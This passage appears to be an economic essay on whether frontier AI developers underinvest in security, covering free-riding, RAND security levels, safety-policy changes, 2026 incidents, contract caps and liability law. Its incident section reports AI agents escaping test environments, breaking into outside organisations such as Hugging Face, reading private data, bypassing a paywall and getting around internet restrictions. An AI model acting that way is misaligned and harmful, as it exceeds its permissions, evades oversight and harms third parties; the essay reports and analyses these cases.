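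Software patching is a good example. In the 1980s and 1990s, many vendors ignored security flaws or were slow to fix them. Outsiders then began to publish the flaws on mailing lists, attacks increased, and Microsoft's customers threatened to switch to Linux, a free rival operating system. Microsoft made security a priority in 2002, and in 2003 it began to release its patches together on a fixed day each month, a practice other vendors later copied. The share of flaws that had a patch ready before they became public rose from 40 per cent in 2005 to more than 85 per cent in 2008–2011.

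Login security improved in a similar way. In 2004 Microsoft introduced a system that required customers to carry a smart card, but it failed because people disliked the cost and the delay. Once most people carried a smartphone, companies such as Duo Security and Okta could use the phone as a second proof of identity. Cisco bought Duo in 2018 for more than $2 billion.

Companies have also found ways to stop one another from free-riding. Four security firms founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014 to share information about attacks. Each member had to contribute at least a thousand pieces of data a day, which the other members scored for quality. The alliance had 36 members by 2023. The leading card companies agreed on common security standards in 2004, with fines or expulsion for companies that fail to protect card data.

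These examples show that the lemons problem and free-riding need not be permanent, but that correction can be slow. Regular patching took roughly two decades to arrive, many customers still don't install the patches, and most successful attacks exploit flaws for which a patch already exists. Above all, correction depends on failures that people notice and that harm somebody who can respond. Microsoft's customers could see the attacks and buy from a competitor.

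An AI developer that leaked customer data would face much the same pressure. Break-ins by agents are visible too, so developers should learn from them fairly quickly, although only after the first victims have been harmed. But if a state copies a model's weights and nobody notices, the developer learns nothing. And if the danger is one catastrophic theft, the developer would learn too late to prevent it.

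Security firms can still help outsiders by making protection cheaper. In the previous section's example, a developer with a private loss of $1,000 million spent $21.6 million and left a 3.2 per cent chance of theft. If a new product makes each dollar twice as effective, the chance of theft falls to 2.2 per cent, and the expected loss to outsiders falls from $285 million to $201 million. But the developer now spends only $17.4 million, while the best amount for society is about $66 million. The product makes everyone safer, but it gives the developer no reason to pay for other people's safety, because security firms can sell only what their customers want to buy.

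### Defences that move the attacker on

Some security spending only diverts a thief to another company. *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (Shim, 2010), a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, models the consequences for two identical companies. In the formulas below, z₁ and z₂ are the companies' security spending, and p is the chance that an attack succeeds directly, which falls as spending rises.

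Untargeted attacks, such as viruses, spread from one company to the other with probability q. The first company's chance of a breach is then:

1 − [1 − p(z₁)] × [1 − q × p(z₂)]

Each company's spending also protects the other. Neither counts that benefit, so both spend too little.

For targeted attacks, Shim assumed that the attacker prefers the weaker company, and wrote the first company's chance of a breach as:

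p(z₁ × z₁/z₂)

A company's security spending has twice the effect if it spends twice as much as its neighbour, and half the effect if it spends half as much. Each company therefore tries to outspend the other, and both spend too much. When they spend equally, half the benefit a company gets from its last dollar is a loss to the other company.

Two developers like the one in the earlier example, each facing a 10 per cent chance of a theft that would cost it $1,000 million, would each spend $21.6 million on security without displacement and $34.7 million with it. (This calculation ignores risk aversion, which Shim's companies have.) If a theft harms nobody else, the extra $13 million is waste. If a theft would also cost outsiders $1,000 million, $34.7 million is the best amount for society, because the two selfish errors cancel out. If it would cost outsiders $9,000 million, the best amount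 is $90 million, and the developers spend far too little even with displacement.

The overinvestment follows from an assumption about how attackers choose, so it needs checking against how companies behave. Shim tested the model on 5,279 responses to Korean business surveys from 2007 and 2008. Each additional targeted attack was associated with a 2.5 per cent higher score on the survey's scale of security investment, and each additional untargeted attack with a 1.2 per cent higher score. (These estimates come from the dissertation's results chapter, although its abstract reports the opposite.) The margins of error overlap, and the model explains very little of the variation between companies. Even a clear difference would not prove overinvestment, because companies may have more to lose from targeted attacks.

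Shim set aside attackers who choose a difficult target for the prestige, and noted that against such attackers a company's defences would benefit others instead of harming them. That exception may matter for frontier developers. A state that wants the most capable model has less reason than a criminal group to settle for a weaker one, so better defences at the leading developer do not simply pass the risk to a rival. When an AI agent breaks into a third party's systems on its own initiative, there is no outside attacker to divert to another target.

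### The cost of a bad rule

Defenders of the market also argue that a government may do worse. Dourado predicts that a tax credit for security would lead companies to reclassify existing staff as security personnel. A rule based on RAND's SL3 benchmark, which sets the security team at 5 per cent of headcount, would encourage the same reclassification. Mandates can require measures that cost more than they are worth, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. Dourado also feared that making Internet providers liable for infected machines would turn them against one another and destroy informal cooperation that already worked. He therefore wants advocates of regulation to show both that a market failure exists and that their remedy would do more good than harm.

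The earlier example suggests how heavy that burden should be. Suppose a regulator does not know whether a theft would cost outsiders $100 million or $9 billion, and makes the developer spend $90 million in either case. If the theft would cost outsiders $100 million, the rule costs society about $45 million more than leaving the developer alone. If it would cost them $9 billion, the rule saves society about $148 million. The rule is worth having if the chance of the higher figure is above roughly 23 per cent.

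If half of the required spending goes on paperwork and new job titles, that chance has to be above 45 per cent for the rule to be worth having, which supports Dourado's insistence on well-designed rules. If the high figure is $99 billion instead of $9 billion, even a rule that wastes half the spending is worth having at a chance of about 4 per cent. Requiring clear proof before acting is much easier to defend for ordinary data leaks than for thefts that might lead to catastrophe.

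## What developers' security record shows

Economic theory can explain why a frontier developer might spend too little on security, but showing that one does requires evidence about the developers themselves, and little of that is public. Critics mostly compare a developer's defences with the attackers it probably faces, or with the promises in its own safety policy. Neither comparison measures underinvestment directly. A developer may have set its own target too high or too low, so whether it meets that target doesn't show whether it spends enough.

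### Budgets and staff

No frontier developer seems to publish its security budget. The best opportunity to learn one came in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* focuses on the security problems that Anthropic disclosed. Neither article gives a figure for security spending. Some of it is probably counted under computing and infrastructure, since isolated servers are infrastructure.

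Even a published security budget would leave out much of what a developer gives up for security. A developer that postpones a model to improve its defences loses revenue and time, neither of which appears as security spending. A budget can also overstate security spending if it includes work that mainly protects the company's own income, such as catching customers who resell access.

Slightly more is known about staff. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team. By February 2024, when he gave the talk, the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. Ladish had left Anthropic by then to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit, so the later figure is an outsider's. There seems to be no public figure for the team's size in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by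 the AI blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), cites the prospectus for a total of about 5,300 employees at the end of September. RAND's 5 per cent rule for SL3 would give a company of that size a security team of about 265. The 2024 team would have had to grow several times over just to remain the same share of Anthropic's staff.

Outside checks on developers have mostly not covered how well they guard their models' weights. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving. This work is useful, but evaluators can study a model closely without testing whether a spy could copy it. The Federal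 Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, may learn more. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 the agency formally demanded information from Anthropic about privacy and the security of its products.

### Estimates of the levels reached

RAND published no grades for individual companies in its 2024 study, but other people have since guessed at them.

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He relied on RAND's ten-page interim paper and conversations with its researchers because the full study had not come out. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most laboratories were moving from SL2 into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that others were much lower. She said that no company publishes this information and that the estimate was her own, though she was well placed to make one as co-leader of an SL5 task force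 of about 40 people from across the industry.

Unlike other developers, Google has described its own security level. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) quotes Google's published description of Gemini 2.5, which says the company had aligned the model's security with RAND's SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that seems to date from about May 2026, gives the newest estimate. It puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 but doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

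| When | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most between SL2 and SL3 | Informed guess by a former member of Anthropic's security team |
| 2025 | Google, quoted by AI Frontiers | SL2 for Gemini 2.5 | The company's own statement |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and entering SL3, with wide variation | Personal estimate by the co-leader of an industry group |
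| About May 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Roughly SL3 | Assertion |

The differences in the table are too small for guesses of this kind to establish a trend, though they might suggest slow progress. The guesses may also overstate developers' security. Thiergart says that most people regard Google as a leader in security, yet Google claimed only SL2 for Gemini 2.5. Google may have been stating the minimum it was ready to vouch for. Thiergart also says that some researchers still kept model weights on laptops in 2025, which breaks a basic rule of SL2.

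A single grade also hides differences within a company. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a control that lets only approved programs run on its machines. RAND lists this control under SL4. Anthropic had also limited how much data could leave, but it enforced the limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. A company can therefore be at SL4 in one respect and SL2 in another, and a thief will look for the weaker protection.

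None of these people thinks developers have reached SL4 overall. If they are right, a leading state hacking group could probably steal a frontier model in an ordinary operation. How much this matters depends on the model. In 2024, Ladish expected that states had already stolen some weights, but he thought the models of the time were not powerful enough for a theft to be catastrophic. Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might rival some of the best-funded hackers. What a thief could take had therefore become much more valuable, while estimates of security had risen by one level at most. This is decent evidence that security has lagged behind the danger, but it doesn't settle whether closing the gap would have been worth the cost.

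### The price of SL5

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had not worked the figure out carefully. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply operating costs of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026. A third of that is $5.7 billion, or about $23 billion over two years at that rate, which is near the low end of Nevo's estimate of tens of billions for full-scale facilities. The match only slightly supports the two estimates, because Ladish meant a yearly share of a much smaller budget and Nevo meant the cost of construction.

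AI Frontiers' August 2025 argument that SL5 was too expensive for any single company has become hard to defend on financial grounds. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. It owes much of this to its suppliers. *The New York Times* counted agreements with suppliers worth up to $807 billion for computing, chips and data centres over the next ten years, and $20 billion is about 2.5 per cent of that.

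The other drawbacks of tighter security are harder to dismiss, because a company with $100 billion in the bank can pay for a guarded building more easily than it can persuade its best researchers to work inside it. AI Frontiers points out that an isolated network slows development and puts off engineers who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also says that developers depend on many foreign staff who would be hard to replace, and that the US government's clearance process is too slow for developers.

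SL5 also takes time to put in place. Thiergart wanted the infrastructure ready within one or two years and thought the work was already about three years late. A developer therefore has to start before it knows whether its models will need so much protection. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that they will need it two years before the developer would otherwise be ready, and that in each of those two years there would be a 10 per cent chance of a theft costing society $100 billion. Preparing early is then worth about $6 billion to society, or $600 million if the theft would cost $10 billion. A developer can therefore be underinvesting if it has not begun to prepare, even if it can reasonably do without SL5 today.

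Ladish and Thiergart think that no company can reach SL5 without a government's help. Ladish's first reason, like Nevo's, is competition. His other reasons aren't financial. Companies normally test their defences by hiring friendly hackers, but these are less skilled than a state's hackers and can't legally plant a spy on the staff or compromise a supplier. Only a government can imitate a state's attack well. Employment law also limits what a private company may ask job applicants, while a government has experience of vetting people and catching spies. Data centres may also need armed guards.

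Ladish favours a partnership between government and technology companies, though he admits he has no clear plan for one. He does not want a government to take over the whole job, because most of the best defensive engineers work for the companies, which can pay them more. He also worries about a government having sole control over such a powerful technology.

The argument that developers need government help is persuasive about vetting and testing, but it applies mainly to SL5. Thiergart says that SL4 and the levels below it do not require the same cooperation between industry and government. Ladish thought that ordinary business incentives might be enough for SL3 and, at some companies, even for SL4. The absence of SL5 is therefore weak evidence that developers underspend, because they could not have reached it by spending alone. SL4 is a better test, because developers could have bought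 much of what it requires, and nobody claims that they have reached it.

### What the safety policies promise

Frontier developers have published policies that tie security to what their models can do. These policies are the closest the developers have come to saying how much security they think they need.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 to SL4. It reserved SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. DeepMind stressed that these were recommendations for the whole industry and that it might follow them only if others did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set a security standard for models with "High" capability but deferred the one for "Critical" models. It listed sensible practices without specifying which attackers they should stop, so an outsider would struggle to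 tell whether OpenAI met the standard.

OpenAI promised extra safeguards for Critical models during development, including models it never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports this because a developer's most dangerous models are often ones the public never sees. Researchers remove the safety training from some copies and train other versions to misbehave for experiments. The essay also argues that the promised measures are vague or missing, and that a small internal model might never go through the tests that would trigger them.

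Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of a developer changing a security promise when it was time to meet it. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3, would protect its weights against most attackers. The exceptions were states that specifically targeted the company, and about ten other groups with resources similar to those states'. In 2025, shortly before declaring that it met the standard, Anthropic also excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

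Critics concluded that Anthropic had changed the wording because it could not meet the old standard. They also argued that the exception was much wider than it looked. Many employees could probably request such access, and an outsider who hacks one of them can reach whatever that employee can. A company that many insiders could steal from is therefore vulnerable to many outsiders too.

The timing makes the critics' explanation plausible, but it is still an inference. There is also a reasonable case for the exception. Restrictions on insiders slow research more than any other part of security, and a developer might put them off until it has a model that a dishonest employee could use to do serious harm. Disclosing an exception is also better than making a broad promise and secretly breaking it. The critics' second point is more troubling, though how serious it is depends on which safeguards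 would keep someone with a hijacked account from reaching the weights.

Because of the exception, meeting ASL-3 would not have put Anthropic at RAND's SL3, which explicitly covers insiders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that spies could apply for jobs under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees to hand over data.

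Anthropic replaced that version of the policy in February 2026 and, as *Semafor* reported, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with security goals for roughly the following year. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this openness and says the roadmap shows how much the company still has to do.

### The incidents of 2026

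*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three lapses at Anthropic in two months. In March 2026, information about Mythos Preview became public before Anthropic intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside contractor on the day Anthropic began its limited release.

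These lapses are poor evidence for the theory that developers neglect other people's losses. The leaked information and code belonged to Anthropic, which had strong commercial reasons to protect them. Ordinary mistakes at a fast-growing company explain the lapses better. In the contractor case, strangers might have suffered if the group had misused the model, but Anthropic also had reasons of its own to take more care.

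Break-ins by AI agents are a better test, because the loss falls mainly on someone other than the developer. CyberScoop reports that over one summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal tests and in some cases reached real systems.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, four days after the announcement, and then moved to contain them. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August.

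Anthropic took longer to disclose its cases. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that the company's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, in incidents that went back to April. According to NDTV, the October prospectus covers four models that entered real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them changed settings and read a person's private data. Anthropic blamed an error in tests it ran with a partner, which left the test environment connected to the Internet against instructions. It said it had informed everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were trying to escape human oversight. These failures probably overlap with the cases announced in July, although NDTV calls them previously undisclosed, so the two sets can't safely be added together.

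Anthropic did not name the outside parties in the prospectus, and nobody has published an estimate of their losses, which might be modest. Another incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 25 October, seems to have done even less damage. Claude got past a paywall without permission and read voter totals for the state of Georgia that were already public.

The cause of Anthropic's break-ins, a missed check on whether a test environment was connected to the Internet, is more revealing than the size of the damage. Such a check costs very little compared with an isolated data centre. A company that misses a cheap precaution that would have protected strangers is easier to fault for taking too little care than one that declines a measure costing billions. Still, one missed check may be bad luck. Repeatedly skipping such checks to save time would be stronger evidence, but neither the prospectus coverage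 nor the July disclosure suggests that Anthropic did so.

### How much an incident can prove

Organisations that spend heavily on security, and have good reason to, also suffer breaches. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost the United States more than $50 billion to develop. Chinese hackers stole many of those designs by starting with the less careful contractors. They also took 22 million records from the office that holds the US government's personnel files. In 2022 Lapsus$, a group made up largely of teenagers, broke into Nvidia, Microsoft and the login company Okta.

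Some failures would occur even if every developer spent the amount that is best for society. In the earlier example, that amount left a 1 per cent chance of theft. If ten developers each faced that chance every year, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be about 40 per cent.

An incident is still some evidence of carelessness. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of a visible incident in any year and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance. If a developer initially seems equally likely to be either, one incident should raise the estimated chance that it is careless from 50 to 80 per cent. A year without an incident should lower that estimate only from 50 to 46 per cent.

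For thefts by states, a clean record is even weaker evidence of good security. Ladish notes that most names on leaked National Security Agency target lists never appeared in public reports of break-ins. If the numbers above apply to thefts and outsiders hear of only one in ten, a year without a reported theft lowers the chance that a developer is careless from 50 per cent to 49.6. Developers have announced several break-ins by their agents and hardly any thefts of weights, but this reflects which failures people notice more than which ones developers prevent.

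### Pauses and their price

Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time after the incidents. *Axios* reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training again. The Associated Press linked the second pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got around restrictions on its Internet access. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

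Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its training. It also told investors that it had postponed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft. NDTV reports that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

These decisions don't prove that the developers were negligent before. A company that learns its agents can break into other people's systems has reason to spend more on security, even if its earlier budget was sensible given what it knew. The pauses count against the view that a developer ignores harm to strangers altogether. Hugging Face bore the first losses, yet OpenAI then gave up weeks of training. Whether OpenAI acted out of concern for the victims, fear of regulators or fear that its next model would do worse,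 the incident hurt OpenAI too.

The larger announcement came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that Anthropic was moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. This is probably the same delay as the one in the prospectus. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the aim was to improve security and the model's behaviour, and that Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. He called six weeks a substantial loss of time, because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. (CyberScoop describes the delay as one of release. Anthropic had held back some releases too, but for a different reason, because its filters against misuse were not good enough.)

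According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had also shifted dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The two groups make up perhaps 3 per cent of the company. Anthropic had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could.

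Anthropic accepted this much delay without an incident to force it, which does not fit a simple picture of neglect. But theft of its weights would greatly harm Anthropic itself, so the delay may show only that it protects its own property. The company also kept smaller research projects going, so the delay disrupted less of its work. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's movement can have many causes.

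Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it little choice. Anthropic may have had little choice about the November delay. It had just become a public company, the Federal Trade Commission was asking about its security, and a new Congress with plans to regulate AI was about to take office.

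## Who pays after a failure: contracts, liability and insurance

A developer that has to pay for other people's losses will take those losses into account whatever its motives. How much it has to pay depends on who was hurt. A business customer has a contract with the developer, but the customer's own clients usually have a contract only with the customer. A stranger has no contract with any of them and must rely on tort law.

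### What the standard contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer can recover at most the fees it paid in the previous twelve months. This liability cap applies to claims for negligence as well as for breach of contract. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost profits, lost revenue and lost data, even if it could have foreseen them, and it supplies the service "as is".

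Anthropic promises to protect a customer's content as it protects its own confidential information, and with at least reasonable care, but breaking this promise does not lift the cap on its liability. The reasonable-care requirement matters more than the first standard, which gives customers only as much protection as Anthropic wants for itself.

The Services Agreement that OpenAI introduced in May 2025 has the same twelve-month cap. OpenAI commits to a list of security measures, which it may change, and will show customers an independent auditor's report once a year if they ask. If it breaks its security or confidentiality commitments, a customer can also claim lost profits, but only up to the cap. The cap does not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than someone making an ordinary mistake. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record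 in an archive of companies' terms, shows that the version in force since January 2026 has the same exceptions. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for services still in beta.

OpenAI's *Business Terms* from 2023 had a similar cap and also disclaimed any guarantee that the service would be secure. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI drops that disclaimer and promises that the service will work as documented, but otherwise still supplies it "as is".

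| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Most a customer can normally recover | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Lost profits after a breach of security commitments | Excluded | Included, up to the cap |
| Exception to the cap for gross negligence | None stated | Yes |
| Lawsuits by outsiders that the developer will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

The last row is about indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of a lawsuit against someone else. If an author sues a customer because the model's output copies her book, the developer will normally defend the customer and pay any damages, without a cap. Neither developer makes that promise for lawsuits over a security failure.

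Developers can therefore accept open-ended liability for a risk that worries their customers. But they may have a good reason to treat security differently, because a copyright dispute may involve only a few customers, while one break-in could expose thousands on the same day.

### A $40 million loss

Suppose a company pays a developer $2 million a year, and a leak at the developer costs the company $10 million in investigations and repairs and $30 million in lost business. Under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's standard contract, the company would recover at most $2 million and bear at least $38 million itself. Anthropic's exclusion of lost profits makes no difference here, because the investigation and repair costs alone exceed the $2 million cap. If those costs were only $500,000, Anthropic would owe at most $500,000 and OpenAI up to $2 million.

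The cap is based on fees already paid, so new customers have less protection. A company that signed up three months ago at the same rate has paid $500,000 and can recover no more than that.

Suppose the same leak would hit 500 such customers, and a new measure would lower its chance by two percentage points. The measure is worth $400 million to the customers, but it saves the developer only $20 million in expected compensation. If all 500 customers left after a leak, and each would otherwise have brought in $800,000 of profit a year for three years, the developer would also lose $1.2 billion in profit. Lowering the chance of that loss is worth another $24 million, which brings the measure's value to the developer to $44 million. The developer would therefore pay $40 million for the measure but not $50 million, even though the customers would gain $400 million.

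The liability caps could add up to a large sum across many customers, even though each one looks small. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a leak that hit most of its business customers could in principle cost it a large part of a year's revenue. It would probably pay much less, because each customer would have to prove its own loss, and Anthropic's terms require private arbitration and bar class actions.

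Individual users have even less reason to claim. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, OpenAI caps its liability to a ChatGPT user at $100 or the user's payments over the past twelve months, whichever is greater. A leak that did $50 of harm to each of ten million people would cost them $500 million altogether, but hardly any would go to arbitration for $50.

### When the customer should bear the loss

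Leaving a loss with the customer is efficient when the customer can prevent it more cheaply than the developer can. Both developers make customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, which is mostly sensible. A customer knows which employees have left and can cancel their logins at almost no cost, whereas the developer would have to guess from unusual activity. If the developer paid for every misused login, customers would take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

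The customer also knows what it has at stake. A bakery and an investment bank might pay the same fees, but the bank's files could include a client's plans for a merger. If the developer had to cover every loss in full and couldn't tell the two apart, it would charge both for the average risk, and the bakery would subsidise the bank. A cap on the developer's liability gives the bank a reason to buy its own insurance or keep its most sensitive files off the service.

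These arguments do not justify the cap when a leak starts inside the developer's systems. A customer can't decide how many of the developer's staff may copy its documents, and it can't test the developer's security. Its only real precaution is to send less data, which may mean giving up much of what it is paying for. A cap then mostly weakens the developer's incentive to prevent leaks. A more sensible contract would set a low cap for losses the customer could have prevented and a high one for failures under the developer's control. OpenAI takes a small step towards this by allowing more kinds of damages when it breaks its own security commitments, but it doesn't raise the cap.

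Customers probably need the liability that these contracts remove, because they have great trouble seeing how secure a developer is. The best defence of a low liability cap is that prices may already reward care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models in which customers who understand a product's dangers pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has a reason to be careful even without liability. But in the same literature, sellers' care tends to fall further below the best level as safety becomes harder for customers to see.

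### Large customers and small ones

A customer can have different terms if the developer agrees to them in writing. Large software buyers often ask for a separate, higher limit for data breaches, called a super-cap. A super-cap of five times the annual fee would raise the limit in the example from $2 million to $10 million, but the customer would still bear $30 million of the loss.

A company that spends $5,000 a year with an AI developer would pay a lawyer more to negotiate than any likely concession would be worth, and the developer has little reason to negotiate over so small an account. The company clicks to accept the standard terms, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice.

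OpenAI sets detailed security conditions when it is the buyer. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to maintain administrative, technical and physical safeguards on every system that handles OpenAI's confidential data.

Even a very large buyer may be unhappy with its suppliers' security. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, complained in an open letter to the bank's suppliers that fierce competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security. Over the previous three years, incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut some of them off and spend heavily on limiting the damage.

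The letter was about software suppliers in general, and any buyer would like more security at the same price. It is still useful evidence because JPMorgan has security experts and enormous purchasing power. If the bank struggles to get the protection it wants, a small law firm has little hope of getting it by bargaining. JPMorgan's bargaining could still help smaller customers if a supplier finds it cheaper to improve one system for everybody than to build a separate one for the bank.

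### The customer's own clients

Suppose a law firm uses an AI model to review a client's documents, and the developer leaks them. The client never agreed to the developer's cap on liability, but it also has no contract with the developer, so its simplest course is to sue the law firm for failing to keep the documents confidential. If the firm has to pay the client $40 million and spends $2 million a year on the model, it can recover at most $2 million from the developer. The developer's indemnity doesn't help, because the client's claim isn't about intellectual property.

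The client could sue the developer instead, but the law firm might still have to pay part of the bill. Anthropic's terms require the customer to cover third parties' claims that relate to the data it supplied, and the cap does not limit this duty. The duty does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract, so the outcome depends largely on whether Anthropic took reasonable care. If it did, and thieves got in anyway, the law firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

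OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar duty covering claims related to the customer's content and to applications the customer builds on the model. It makes no explicit exception for a breach by OpenAI. But US courts tend to require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so OpenAI might not be able to pass on the cost of a leak that was its own fault.

Holding the law firm responsible makes some sense, since it chose to put the client's documents into the model and could have left out the most sensitive ones. But it has no control over what happens to them afterwards. The client has even less control and may not know which model its lawyers use.

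### What a stranger has to prove

Healey and colleagues point out that people who use software typically waive the maker's liability when they accept its terms of service. People who never accepted those terms haven't waived anything, so no cap limits their claims. But in the United States they would usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

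The American judge Learned Hand set out a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a sunken barge. Under this test, someone is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss, including losses to strangers. If a developer always had to pay when it failed this test, it would have an incentive to count other people's losses, even if the market gave it none.

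The test is easy to apply to a cheap precaution, such as checking that a test environment is not connected to the Internet. It is much harder to apply to RAND's SL4, because experts disagree about how much its measures would reduce the chance of theft. A court would also look at what other developers do. If none has reached SL4, a victim will struggle to show that one developer was careless for not reaching it.

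A victim who proves carelessness may still get no compensation if the loss is purely financial. American courts often reject such claims from people who had no dealings with the defendant, partly because one accident can affect the income of so many people. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to local businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose a day's sales and recover nothing from the developer.

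Crimes by third parties also complicate the case, because the developer can argue that the person who misused the model is to blame. The victim will reply that the developer should have foreseen the misuse, and developers have made that reply easier by warning of such crimes themselves. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that state-backed hackers could gain access to its models and that criminals could use them in cyberattacks.

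Proving causation is the biggest obstacle to holding a developer liable when harm is spread across many victims. Suppose criminals would normally cripple ten hospitals in a year, costing each $20 million, but with a stolen model they cripple fifteen. The theft has caused $100 million of harm, but nobody can tell which five hospitals would otherwise have escaped. Each of the fifteen can show only a one-in-three chance that the theft made the difference. A civil court normally requires more than an even chance, so all fifteen would lose and the developer would pay nothing.

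If the criminals cripple 25 hospitals instead, each victim can show a 60 per cent chance. All 25 could then win, and the developer would pay $500 million for a theft that caused $300 million of harm. The usual rule can therefore overcharge a developer whose stolen model was the main cause of the attacks, and it charges nothing when the model made many attacks slightly more likely. (This assumes that victims have good statistics, which they usually won't.)

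Courts have occasionally made exceptions. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, to claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a reasonable guide to responsibility. There is no similar guide for attacks in which criminals could have used any of several models. Trout also expects that, without significant changes in the law, the difficulty of proving causation will protect developers from claims over many harms that arise when AI agents interact.

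Owners of systems that an AI agent has entered are in a far better position, since the break-in is much easier to trace. OpenAI and METR published reports on what the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Victims of ordinary break-ins seldom have such good evidence. Liability could therefore give developers a real incentive to prevent break-ins by AI agents, if the losses are large enough to be worth a lawsuit.

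### Europe's new rule for software

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for certain injuries even if it was not careless. The new version expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

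Several of its rules address the problems that strangers face under American law. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety when they decide whether a product is defective. The maker cannot exclude liability by contract, and it remains fully liable to the victim when a hacker exploits the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the defect caused the harm once the victim shows that this is likely.

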